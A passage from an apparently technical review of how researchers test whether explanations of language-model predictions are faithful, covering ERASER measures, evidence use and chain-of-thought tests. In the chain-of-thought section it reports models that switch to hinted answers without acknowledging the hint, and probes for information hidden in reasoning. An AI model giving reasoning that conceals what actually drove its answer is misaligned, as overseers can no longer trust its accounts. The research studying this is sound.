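| Comprehensiveness | Fall in confidence without the top tokens | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in confidence with only the top tokens | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether confidence rises as more important tokens are added | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | Whether tokens with higher scores have larger effects when removed | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
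| Fraction to flip | Share of top tokens to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Top-token flip | Whether deleting the top token changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they have the highest diagnosticity and require little computation. Their lead over monotonicity is small, and monotonicity scored slightly higher than both on the SST2 sentences. The very low figure for the top-token flip comes mostly from ties, not from random explanations scoring higher. Deleting one word rarely changes a label, so both explanations usually get the same score, and a tie does not count as a success.

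Chan and colleagues' test provides some of the best evidence for ERASER's measures, but it shows only a modest ability to tell real explanations from random numbers. Comprehensiveness scored the real explanation no higher than random numbers about a quarter of the time, so a single score is a poor basis for judging an individual explanation. Researchers usually want to know whether LIME is better than gradients, or whether a convincing explanation is wrong. A measure could do well at telling LIME from random numbers without showing either.

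It is also uncertain whether the explanations treated as faithful in these pairs are faithful. In the planted-token experiments, one version of integrated gradients found the ordered pair in SST2 with a precision of only 0.10 on BERT, about the same as random scores. LIME and single-word deletion, which supplied some of the supposedly faithful explanations, also work by removing words, so Ju and colleagues' objection about tests that favour similar methods applies here. Chan and colleagues suggest instead using a simple model, such as a linear regression, whose weights determine the correct explanation.

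Later results were much less favourable. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency, on tasks that included ERASER's Evidence Inference and MultiRC. On average, then, both measures scored the real explanation higher less than half the time. The soft versions reached 0.529 and 0.462. Comprehensiveness again scored higher than sufficiency, but the figures depended heavily on the task, so a measure's diagnosticity on film reviews does not necessarily hold on other tasks. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) has since extended diagnosticity to written explanations by editing models' knowledge.

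### Disagreement among measures

Chan and colleagues began their study because the measures contradicted one another. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", they ranked four explanations of the convolutional network's prediction, where 1 is best:

| Explanation | Sufficiency | Fraction to flip |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word deletion | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 |
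| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

LIME's explanation scores best on one measure and worst on the other, while single-word deletion does the reverse. One example sentence cannot show how common such reversals are, but the 2023 study also found, over whole datasets, that which attribution methods scored best depended on which of its measures was used.

The measures can be expected to disagree sometimes because they check different things. Sarpong and Commey point out that researchers have turned faithfulness into several tests that are not equivalent, and Sun adds that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The fraction to flip, for instance, depends partly on what the model predicts for an empty text. If the model gives the empty text and the full text the same label, deleting words may never change the label, however good the ranking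 is. Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity scores give a reason to trust sufficiency more than the fraction to flip on average, but they don't show which of the two was right about this sentence.

### Models with nothing to learn

The expected attributions are also known when nothing in the input predicts the label. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a successor from 2024, on 8,000 of these sequences at a time. As expected, the models did no better than chance on new sequences. Because neither position nor token was related to the label, an unbiased attribution method should have ranked each position first about equally often.

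The methods instead systematically favoured some positions. Kamp and colleagues measured how far each method's choices were from an even spread over the 20 positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the full stops and commas, the simple gradient scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it strongly favoured the start of the sequence. LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. The patterns varied with the random seed, but by more than chance could explain.

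They then applied ERASER's measures to sequences in which every punctuation mark occurred once, and the measures did not expose the most biased method. Comprehensiveness was between 0.00 and 0.01 for all six attribution methods, and sufficiency was between −0.07 and 0.00. Someone who looked only at sufficiency, where zero is normally a very good score, would conclude that all six methods had found faithful explanations. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measures cannot detect this kind of bias in models that have failed to learn their task. They suggest that scores near zero on both measures could instead indicate that the model has found nothing to exploit.

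That suggestion needs another test because Kamp and colleagues say they tracked the probability of the correct label, whereas ERASER tracks the probability of the label the model predicted. Suppose deleting a token lowers the model's confidence in its prediction by 0.3. If the prediction matches the random label, this counts as a drop of 0.3. If it doesn't, the probability of the correct label rises by 0.3, which counts as a drop of −0.3. With random labels, the two cases are about equally common and cancel out, so the average would be close to zero even if single tokens strongly affected the model's predictions.

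## Whether models use the evidence a task supplies

Researchers know that a planted token drives a model's predictions because they put it there. In most real tasks, they don't know what the model relied on, but people can identify the evidence it should use, such as the phrases in a review that express an opinion or the sentence in a report that answers a question. Deleting that evidence tests whether the model uses it, rather than whether an explanation of the model is faithful. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it without that evidence.

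### Human rationales under removal tests

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of passages that people had marked in six datasets. Movie Reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI came from ERASER. The other two were film-review sentences (SST) and Wikipedia comments in which annotators had highlighted personal attacks.

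Many human rationales did not score well, even though researchers often use them as the standard for judging a model's rationales. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four kinds of model tested, yet deleting the human rationale lowered its confidence by an average of only 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. In five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for much simpler classifiers, so the same rationale can score worse with a more accurate model.

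Some of the low scores came from incomplete human rationales. One FEVER item claims that *No Way Out* was released in 1997, but the annotator's rationale left out the album's title. When the model was given only the rationale, it lost nearly all its confidence. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, and deleting it changed almost nothing because the other remained. In an e-SNLI item, by contrast, the human rationale was reasonable. A man *sits* on a couch in one sentence and is *laying* down on it in the other, yet the model had almost no confidence in its answer when given only the rationale. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to learn that the two words conflict.

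Scores can also be misleadingly good. The comment "makes sense. have a good one" contains no attack, so its human rationale is empty. That rationale scored as almost perfectly sufficient because the model labels even an empty text as harmless.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring how much the model's confidence depends on the text at all. Let $m(\varnothing)_j$ be its confidence in the original label when it receives an empty text. In the notation used earlier, their first normalised score is:

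$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j}{m(x)_j - m(\varnothing)_j}$$

Normalised sufficiency is the share of the text's effect on the model's confidence that the rationale produces by itself. Basu and Chakraborty later used a retention score with the same formula.

Carton and colleagues limit both scores to the range from 0 to 1, and higher is better for both. Suppose two models respond identically to a review and its rationale, but differently to an empty text:

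| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full text | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence on the rationale alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Confidence with the rationale removed | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Confidence on an empty text | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.67 | 0.88 |

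ERASER gives both models the same scores. But model A already favours the label when given no text, and the full review raises its confidence by only 0.30. Removing the rationale eliminates most of that increase. For model B, the review raises confidence by 0.80, and most of the increase remains without the rationale.

Normalisation changed some conclusions. On FEVER, deleting the evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalisation removed most of this gap, so the gap had reflected the model's bias towards one label. A similar gap between positive and negative film reviews remained. Normalisation needs only one extra run of the model, but an empty text is itself an unfamiliar input, and the ratio becomes unstable when the model assigns nearly the same confidence to the full and empty texts.

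Giving RoBERTa only the human rationales on MultiRC lowered its confidence by about 0.15 on average but raised its accuracy. On the SST sentences, confidence fell by nearly the same amount, and accuracy fell too. In four of the six datasets, a new model trained only on rationales was more accurate on them than the original model. This suggests that part of the original model's difficulty came from the unfamiliar format, not from missing evidence.

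Carton and colleagues removed random shares of a rationale and tracked both normalised scores to see how its words work together. The either-word and both-words models from earlier illustrate how to read the results. In the either-word model, if *superb* is dropped from the rationale *excellent*, *superb*, the remaining word is still sufficient, but comprehensiveness falls to zero because *superb* is now in the leftover text. In the both-words model, if *bad* is dropped from *not*, *bad*, sufficiency collapses, but comprehensiveness stays at its maximum because the leftover text contains only half of the phrase.

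Sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness quickly on both film-review datasets and the Wikipedia comments, so the human rationales there were redundant. The pattern was reversed on e-SNLI, where the model has to compare two sentences, so the marked words depended on one another. Carton and colleagues had only six datasets, so they could not tell whether such differences came from the tasks or from the instructions to annotators.

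### Deleting evidence and rewriting it

Deletion often leaves a text with no correct label. Without *great* and *love*, the running example becomes "This movie is. I it.", which is neither positive nor negative. Researchers can measure how a model's prediction changes, but they can't judge whether the new prediction is correct. They can instead rewrite the evidence so that the correct label changes.

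In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowd workers to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label became correct, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Someone editing the running example might write "This movie is dull. I hate it." Classifiers trained on only the original or only the edited texts did badly on the other set, but classifiers trained on both sets did well on both.

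*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner et al., 2020) used similar edits for testing. Experts made small edits to test items from ten existing datasets, usually changing the correct answer. Models performed up to 25% worse on the resulting contrast sets than on the original tests. The contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues differ from these because they were made by deleting a phrase without replacing it.

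Unlike deletion, rewriting keeps the text natural. It also leaves no redundant evidence for the old answer, because the editor has to change all of it before the new label is correct.

Editing the evidence can also reveal whether a model uses it correctly. For example, a classifier may take "not bad" as criticism and label a favourable review negative. Deleting the phrase lowers the classifier's confidence in that label, so comprehensiveness is high even though the classifier misread the phrase. If an editor changes "not bad" to "bad" and the label stays negative, comparing the two answers reveals the mistake, because the two reviews should have different labels.

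Deletion is better than editing at locating the evidence a classifier uses. A classifier that correctly switches to negative on "This movie is dull. I hate it." may have responded to *dull*, to *hate* or to both, and deleting the words one at a time helps to separate these cases. Editors also change only what they regard as evidence, so they will probably leave *Iran* alone even if a classifier relies on it, as in the earlier example of a misleading rationale. The classifier's failure to switch will reveal a problem, but identifying *Iran* as the cause requires deleting or replacing that word. Deletion also takes less work, because nobody has to write new text or decide on a new label.

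### Four versions of the same question

Many language models now answer questions from supplied text, either a long document from the user or the passages that a retrieval system ranks as most relevant in a collection. A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the text, because it might have given the same answer without it. If the answer is wrong, the evidence may never have reached the model, or the model may have failed to use it.

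Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates these possibilities by asking each question under four conditions:

- With no evidence, the model receives only the question.
- With the full context, it receives the evidence among many irrelevant passages.
- With retrieved evidence, it receives the three passages that a keyword search ranks highest.
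- With the supporting evidence alone, it receives just the passages that annotators linked to the answer.

Each condition gets a score $S$ for how closely the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. The evidence utilisation of condition $c$ is:

$$\frac{S_c - S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{support}} - S_{\text{none}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the model gained as much from condition $c$ as from the supporting evidence alone, and 0 means that it gained nothing over answering without evidence. Carton and colleagues' normalised sufficiency has the same form, but it measures how much of the full text's effect the evidence produces by itself, while Xia's measures how much of the evidence's effect remains when other text surrounds it.

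On questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one passage, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.212 with no evidence, 0.793 with the supporting evidence alone and 0.763 with the full context. The full context raised the score by 0.551, compared with 0.581 for the supporting evidence alone, which gives a utilisation of 0.551/0.581, or 0.95. With retrieved evidence the model scored 0.593, for a utilisation of 0.66. Xia's published figures, 0.906 and 0.639, differ because they are averages of separate ratios for groups of similar questions, with each ratio limited to the range from 0 to 1.

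The table gives the published figures for five open-weight models on HotpotQA, a similar dataset called 2WikiMultiHopQA, and synthetic questions placed in texts of about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

| Model | Synthetic, full | Synthetic, retrieved | HotpotQA, full | HotpotQA, retrieved | 2Wiki, full | 2Wiki, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.583 | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.639 | 0.610 | 0.381 |
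| Qwen3-14B | 0.535 | 0.994 | 0.787 | 0.557 | 0.534 | 0.367 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.515 | 0.842 | 0.719 | 0.536 | 0.369 | 0.215 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.760 | 0.938 | 0.742 | 0.568 | 0.371 | 0.254 |
| Mistral-Small3.1-24B | 0.625 | 0.996 | 0.809 | 0.539 | 0.596 | 0.308 |

Every model did better with retrieved passages than with the full context on the synthetic questions, but worse on the other two datasets. On those two, the keyword search often missed part of the chain of facts, so low utilisation there doesn't mean the models ignored what they received. Retrieving 16 passages by similarity of meaning raised Gemma3-12B's utilisation of retrieved evidence on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 0.215 to 0.362, close to its 0.369 with the full context.

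In a separate experiment on 3,200 synthetic questions, Xia varied the length of the text. Qwen2.5-14B's utilisation of the full context was 0.999 at about 4,000 tokens, 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. At 32,000 tokens, utilisation was close to zero unless the evidence lay in the last fifth of the text, and it reached 1.000 when the evidence lay in the last tenth. Xia interprets this as a failure to find and use evidence in long inputs.

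The figures are suspiciously regular, though. From 8,000 tokens upwards, utilisation roughly halves each time the length doubles, as it would if only the last 5,000 tokens or so reached the model. Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B show almost the same decline. Xia reports setting the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so any cut would have been unintended. Counting the tokens each model actually processed would show whether the inputs were cut. If they were, the synthetic scores are low because the models never received some of the evidence, not because they failed to use it.

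The measure also excludes questions that the supporting evidence doesn't help with, because the ratio is meaningless for them. For the first three models in the table, this removed 9 or 10 of the 38 groups of HotpotQA questions. All the removed groups ask for comparisons, and the models averaged about 0.70 to 0.78 on them without evidence. Xia therefore also reports the ordinary answer scores for all questions, and these too favour the full context on HotpotQA.

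### Judging evidence and acting on it

A model may fail to use evidence because it can't identify the evidence as relevant, or because its assessment of the evidence doesn't affect its answer. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 distinguished these explanations by testing the assessment and the answer in separate requests.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond when a tool or a user proposes an answer. The "evidence" in their experiments is this proposed answer, not a passage to read. In one example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. Twelve models solved problems unaided, judged whether a proposed answer was correct, and solved problems with a proposed answer in view.

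The contrast was sharpest on logic puzzles that require the model to choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to check. When the models were asked to check incorrect solutions and could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of them. When asked to solve the same puzzles with an incorrect solution in view, all twelve adopted it at least 93% of the time. Qwen3-32B adopted every incorrect solution, although it had rejected all of them when checking.

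However, the models may not have had these judgements available when they answered. When they had to judge a whole solution in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance. If a model can reach an assessment only by writing out its working, that assessment cannot guide an answer it gives without that working.

Results on physics and molecular biology problems suggest that this is only part of the explanation. The models could use up to 4,096 tokens of working before answering, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply briefly, but only 21% in the third of cases where it wrote the most working. In most combinations of model and task, a model was about as likely to adopt a wrong answer it had rejected as any other wrong answer.

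Kawada and Kellis also intervened on the models' internal vectors. In a Llama model, they could tell from the vectors whether a proposed answer had passed the model's check, but shifting the vectors in the direction that carried this information left the decision effectively unchanged. The same intervention did change a Gemma model's decisions. The Llama result, like Elazar and colleagues' erasure of properties from BERT, illustrates that finding information inside a model does not establish that the model uses it.

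Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested models on 500 synthetic cases with conflicting information about a situation. In one set of tests, two sources support opposite conclusions. One source has been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. Zhang and colleagues asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which conclusion it supported. They then swapped the two records, leaving everything else unchanged. This is a rewriting test because it changes the evidence while keeping the text natural.

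The table shows results for eight of the thirteen models on the 300 most closely controlled cases. The last column shows how much more or less often the model chose a conclusion when the better record moved to the source supporting that conclusion.

| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
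| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

All eight models could almost always identify the more reliable source, but only some used that information. Zhang and colleagues do not treat either conclusion as correct, since nothing in the case settles the question. But if the two conclusions are the only possibilities and start out equally likely, and the sources make mistakes independently at their past rates, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the more reliable source's conclusion. By this natural standard, a model whose choice never changes leaves useful evidence unused.

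A model that neglects one kind of evidence may respond strongly to another. GPT-5.4 made little use of the sources' records, but its choice changed by 70.2 points depending on whether reports came from separate observations or repeated a single one. Qwen3.5-27B's choice changed by 43.7 points with the order of the reports on the page, which should not matter. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal these differences. When Zhang and colleagues added a trusted record that settled the question, all eight models answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time.

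Zhang and colleagues then tested whether presenting evidence differently could make three Qwen models use the evidence they had been neglecting. They added a section containing no new evidence to each of the 500 cases. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each of the two larger models' choices changed after the swap. The figures for irrelevant text and for organised facts are calculated from the differences they report.

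| Added section | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relevant facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts organised by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating facts already in the text made both models respond to them. Organising the facts added little, but a general rule for weighing evidence had a large effect. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the sources' records under any condition, though the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports were independent.

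The irrelevant text alone reduced the effect of page order on Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points. Without this control, some of the improvement would have been wrongly attributed to restating the evidence. The experiment covered only three models from one family. Still, if restating a fact can make a model use it, a model that shows no effect in one test may still be able to use the same evidence when it is presented differently.

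### Measures for generated text

To adapt ERASER's scores to generated text, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* replaces the label with one sentence of the model's output. Let $y$ be that sentence, $r$ the prompt sentences chosen as its rationale, and $F$ a measure of how well newly generated text preserves $y$:

$$\text{sufficiency} = F(\text{text generated from } r,\ y)$$

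$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(\text{text generated from } x \setminus r,\ y)$$

High sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are better here, because both scores measure how much of the statement survives.

The researchers had language models write short biographies from lists of facts, and compared two versions of $F$, among others. In one, a separate model judges whether the new text supports the original sentence. The other uses the probability that the original model gives to its own sentence, without generating new text. This probability is rescaled so that 0 is its value with an empty prompt and 1 is its value with the full prompt. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. ESCI, the researchers' own method, is a small network trained to predict which prompt sentences influenced an output sentence.

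| How the rationale was chosen | Sufficiency, support | Comprehensiveness, support | Sufficiency, probability | Comprehensiveness, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.922 | 0.197 |
| LIME | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.830 | 0.409 |
| ESCI | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.658 | 0.534 |
| Llama's own choice | 0.523 | 0.457 | 0.436 | 0.583 |
| Random | 0.408 | 0.652 | 0.420 | 0.600 |

When the other model judges support, removing the rationale seems to have a limited effect, whichever method selected it. Even after the sentences with matching words are removed, the score is 0.542. The researchers attribute this to stored knowledge.

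Their scoring rule may also be partly responsible. The judge estimates the probability that a text supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, but the score is calculated from only the first two probabilities. If a new biography omits someone's birthplace, the judge might give support and contradiction a probability of 0.02 each and "neither" 0.96, which would produce a score of 0.02/0.04, or 0.5. A score near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the model remembered the fact.

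The probability version accounts for stored knowledge by subtracting what the model could have produced from an empty prompt. On this scale, removing the sentences with matching words leaves only 0.197 of the prompt's effect. The same deletion therefore looks weak or strong depending on how researchers compare the two texts. The researchers prefer the judge's version, partly because some attribution methods use the model's probabilities and would have an advantage on a probability-based measure.

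A model's later sentences also depend on its earlier ones, which it takes as input. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that common attribution methods measure only the direct influence of the prompt on each output sentence. Their method, CAGE, builds a graph with an arrow from each earlier sentence to every later one it influenced. Any attribution method can supply the arrows' weights. CAGE adjusts them so that none is negative and the weights into each generated sentence add up to 1.

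Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem in two sentences. The first is an intermediate step that depends equally on prompt sentences 1 and 2. The second is the final answer, which has a weight of 0.6 on the intermediate step and 0.4 on prompt sentence 3. Direct attribution gives credit only to sentence 3. CAGE also multiplies the weights along each path, so sentences 1 and 2 receive 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 each and sentence 3 receives 0.4. If $A$ is the table of direct weights and $I$ is the identity matrix, the total influence over all paths is:

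$$A(I - A)^{-1}$$

To test these attributions, Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the probability of the original output after each replacement. This applies the cumulative deletion used in ERASER's averaged comprehensiveness to sentences. In all 80 comparisons in their main results, the probability fell faster with CAGE's rankings than with those from direct attribution. The average improvement was 11% on two information-retrieval and question-answering datasets and 16% on arithmetic problems. They did not run a matching sufficiency test in these comparisons.

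They also inserted irrelevant sentences into the arithmetic problems, so they knew which sentences should receive no credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. But the measure rewards spreading credit evenly over the relevant sentences, which is right only if the model relied on them about equally.

Deleting evidence from the prompt can also fail to reveal that the model used it, because the model may have already copied it into its own output. If researchers keep an intermediate step such as "Tom now has 12 apples", the model can still reach the final answer without the prompt sentences that gave it the 12. Researchers have to decide whether to keep the intermediate text or have the model write it again after the deletion.

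### Evidence the model already knows

Stored knowledge works like a second copy of the evidence that researchers cannot delete from the input. Kawada and Kellis's account of how models combine evidence with their initial leanings shows how large the problem could be. For a choice between two answers, it states:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + t$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the proposed answer before it sees the evidence, and $p$ is the probability afterwards. The weight $w$ measures how much the model's initial leaning still counts, and $t$ is the strength of the evidence's push. On arithmetic problems, they estimated $w$ at between 0.20 and 0.65 for nine models. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and $t$ is 4:

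| Probability without the evidence | Probability with the evidence | Fall when the evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.948 | 0.848 |
| 0.90 | 0.994 | 0.094 |

The evidence is equally strong in both rows, but comprehensiveness is nine times higher when the model didn't already give the answer a high probability. Kawada and Kellis fitted their equation to proposed answers, not documents, so these numbers only illustrate the problem. A low removal score may mean that the model didn't use the passage, or that it already gave a high probability to the answer the passage supports.

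Xia's condition with no evidence helps identify questions that a model can answer from memory. If a model answers a question correctly without any documents, deleting a passage from that question's documents reveals little about whether the model uses them. Researchers can exclude such questions, but their results then apply only to questions that the model can't answer from memory.

Rewriting a passage can make it conflict with the model's memory, as with the altered earnings figure in the company report. If the answer follows the new figure, the model can use the report. If the model gives the old figure, it may be relying on memory, or it may have read the new figure and rated it unlikely. Kawada and Kellis found that models more readily adopt a proposed answer that they already rate as likely, so a model that resists an altered figure might still have relied on the report when it contained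 the expected figure.

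## Interventions on written explanations and reasoning

ERASER's scores require the rationale to be part of the input. If a model labels the review "This movie is great. I love it." positive and explains that the reviewer clearly enjoyed the film, the explanation contains no text from the review that researchers could delete to measure comprehensiveness or keep to measure sufficiency.

Chain-of-thought reasoning also differs from an explanation written after the answer, because the reasoning is part of the model's input when it generates the answer. Researchers can therefore change the question, the reasoning or the model's stored knowledge.

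### Inserting words into the input

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tested explanations by adding words to the input instead of removing them. For each input, their software tried four insertions at each of four positions to find one that changed the model's prediction. An explanation of the new prediction counts as unfaithful if it mentions none of the inserted words.

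In one example, a model compared a description of a musician in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and judged that the first neither supported nor contradicted the second. When the software changed *suit* to *blue suit*, the model's judgment changed to contradiction. Its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention *blue*, the only word added.

The models tested were versions of T5, an older language model, trained to give both a label and an explanation. The test found unfaithful explanations for up to 37% of items in e-SNLI, 59% in CoS-E and 52% in ComVE, a set of commonsense questions. It made no consistent difference whether a model wrote its explanation before or after choosing the label.

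These rates depend on how many insertions the software tries, since more attempts will find more that change a label. If none does, the test is inconclusive. A faithful explanation may also omit the new word because the insertion made the model rely on different words elsewhere in the text, which the explanation correctly names. Atanasova and colleagues think this is rare but did not check. They also acknowledge that some insertions make the text incoherent, and that an explanation can omit the new word while accurately reporting other reasons.

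Atanasova and colleagues also devised a counterpart to sufficiency, which turns the explanation into a new input and checks whether the model repeats its prediction. Many e-SNLI explanations follow templates such as "X is the same as Y", so X and Y can serve as the new pair of sentences. New inputs could be built this way for 39% to 45% of items, and the prediction changed for roughly a fifth of those. In ComVE, a model has to pick the sentence that violates common sense. One model picked "Monkeys have long necks" over "Giraffes have long necks" and explained that monkeys have short necks. When this explanation replaced the sentence about giraffes, the model picked the explanation as the nonsensical sentence. Such reversals occurred for 23% to 40% of items. An explanation that leads to a reversal counts as unfaithful, but the new input may only lack context that the model needed. The method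 also needs rules written for each dataset, and they could not find any for CoS-E.

### Adding a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied a similar idea to chain-of-thought reasoning in 2023. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes it, they reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position, and their reasoning never mentioned the pattern. When the pattern led them to a wrong answer, they still wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

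Later versions often state the hint outright, such as by saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The reasoning counts as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. But the reasoning may be incomplete rather than wrong, or the person or program checking it may have missed an indirect acknowledgment. Researchers later disputed both points.

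### Changing the reasoning itself

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning that a 175-billion-parameter model had written while keeping the question the same. They used four kinds of change, each meant to detect a particular way the reasoning could be unfaithful.

| Change to the reasoning | Result that counts against faithfulness | What else could produce it |
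|---|---|---|
| Cut it off early and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same | The model can supply the missing steps itself |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The answer stays the same | The model silently corrected the mistake, or the edit was not really a mistake |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Accuracy falls, as it would if the wording carried hidden information | The rewording lost some of the content |
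| Replace all of it with dots | Accuracy is higher than with no reasoning, as it would be if the model used the extra tokens for hidden computation | The unusual text itself affects the answers |

Later researchers usually score the last two tests by whether the answer changes instead of by accuracy. They count reasoning as unfaithful if rewording it changes the answer, or if replacing it with dots leaves the answer the same.

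One question asked what percentage of a population own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. After another model changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the tested model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so its answer depended on the written reasoning.

How much the answer depended on the written reasoning varied by task. Lanham and colleagues used an area over the curve, much like AOPC, to measure how often the answer changed. When they cut the reasoning short, the value was 0.44 on algebra problems but only 0.02 on easy science questions. Reasoning that changed many answers did not always improve accuracy much. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, had the second-highest value, 0.26, but reasoning raised accuracy there by only 1 point. Rewording the reasoning left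 accuracy almost the same, and replacing it with dots did not raise accuracy above answering without reasoning, so the model was probably not hiding information in its phrasing or using the extra tokens for useful computation.

A 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did on seven of the eight tasks. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks, but the comparison more directly shows that reasoning changes fewer of the larger models' answers. A model that can answer a question straight away may still describe accurately how it does so, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is settled can be faithful. They could not tell how much weight each test deserved because they had no independent way to learn how the model reached its answers.

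### Making the model unlearn a step

Stored knowledge complicates these tests as it does removal tests, because a model can recall a fact that researchers have deleted from its reasoning. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that editing the text measures only contextual faithfulness, meaning whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. They wanted to measure parametric faithfulness, meaning whether the reasoning matches how the model uses the knowledge stored in its parameters.

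Their method has four steps:

1. Have the model write its reasoning, and split it into sentences.
2. Train a copy of the model to make one sentence less likely, updating only the layers thought to store facts.
3. Ask the copy the original question and have it answer without writing any reasoning.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each sentence. The reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer.

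They checked that the training had not simply damaged the model. On average, the altered copies gave the same answers as the original to at least 94.8% of other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Across four models and four datasets, unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of questions, while inserting a mistake into the text changed the answer for 16% to 65%. Unlearning changed a higher share of answers in 12 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests that tests on the text can miss reasoning that reflects the model's knowledge.

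If the answer doesn't change, the reasoning may be unfaithful, but the unlearning may also have failed, or the model may be able to reach the same answer another way. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness. But the figures could also be too high, because longer reasoning gives the method more chances to find a sentence whose unlearning changes the answer, and one is enough. A changed answer shows that the model needed the knowledge in a sentence, but doesn't show that it followed the argument containing that sentence. The method also applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning, so it excludes questions where reasoning changes the answer.

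People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly (0.15) with the effect of unlearning that step.

### Testing the measures on edited models

These measures need to be tested against known answers, just as attribution methods are tested with planted words. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava built such a test in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*. They again measured diagnosticity, which is how often a measure scores the faithful explanation in a pair higher than the unfaithful one. Random scores had served as the unfaithful explanation for attribution methods, but random text would not work here because it is not believable, and any measure might give it a low score for that reason rather than for being unfaithful.

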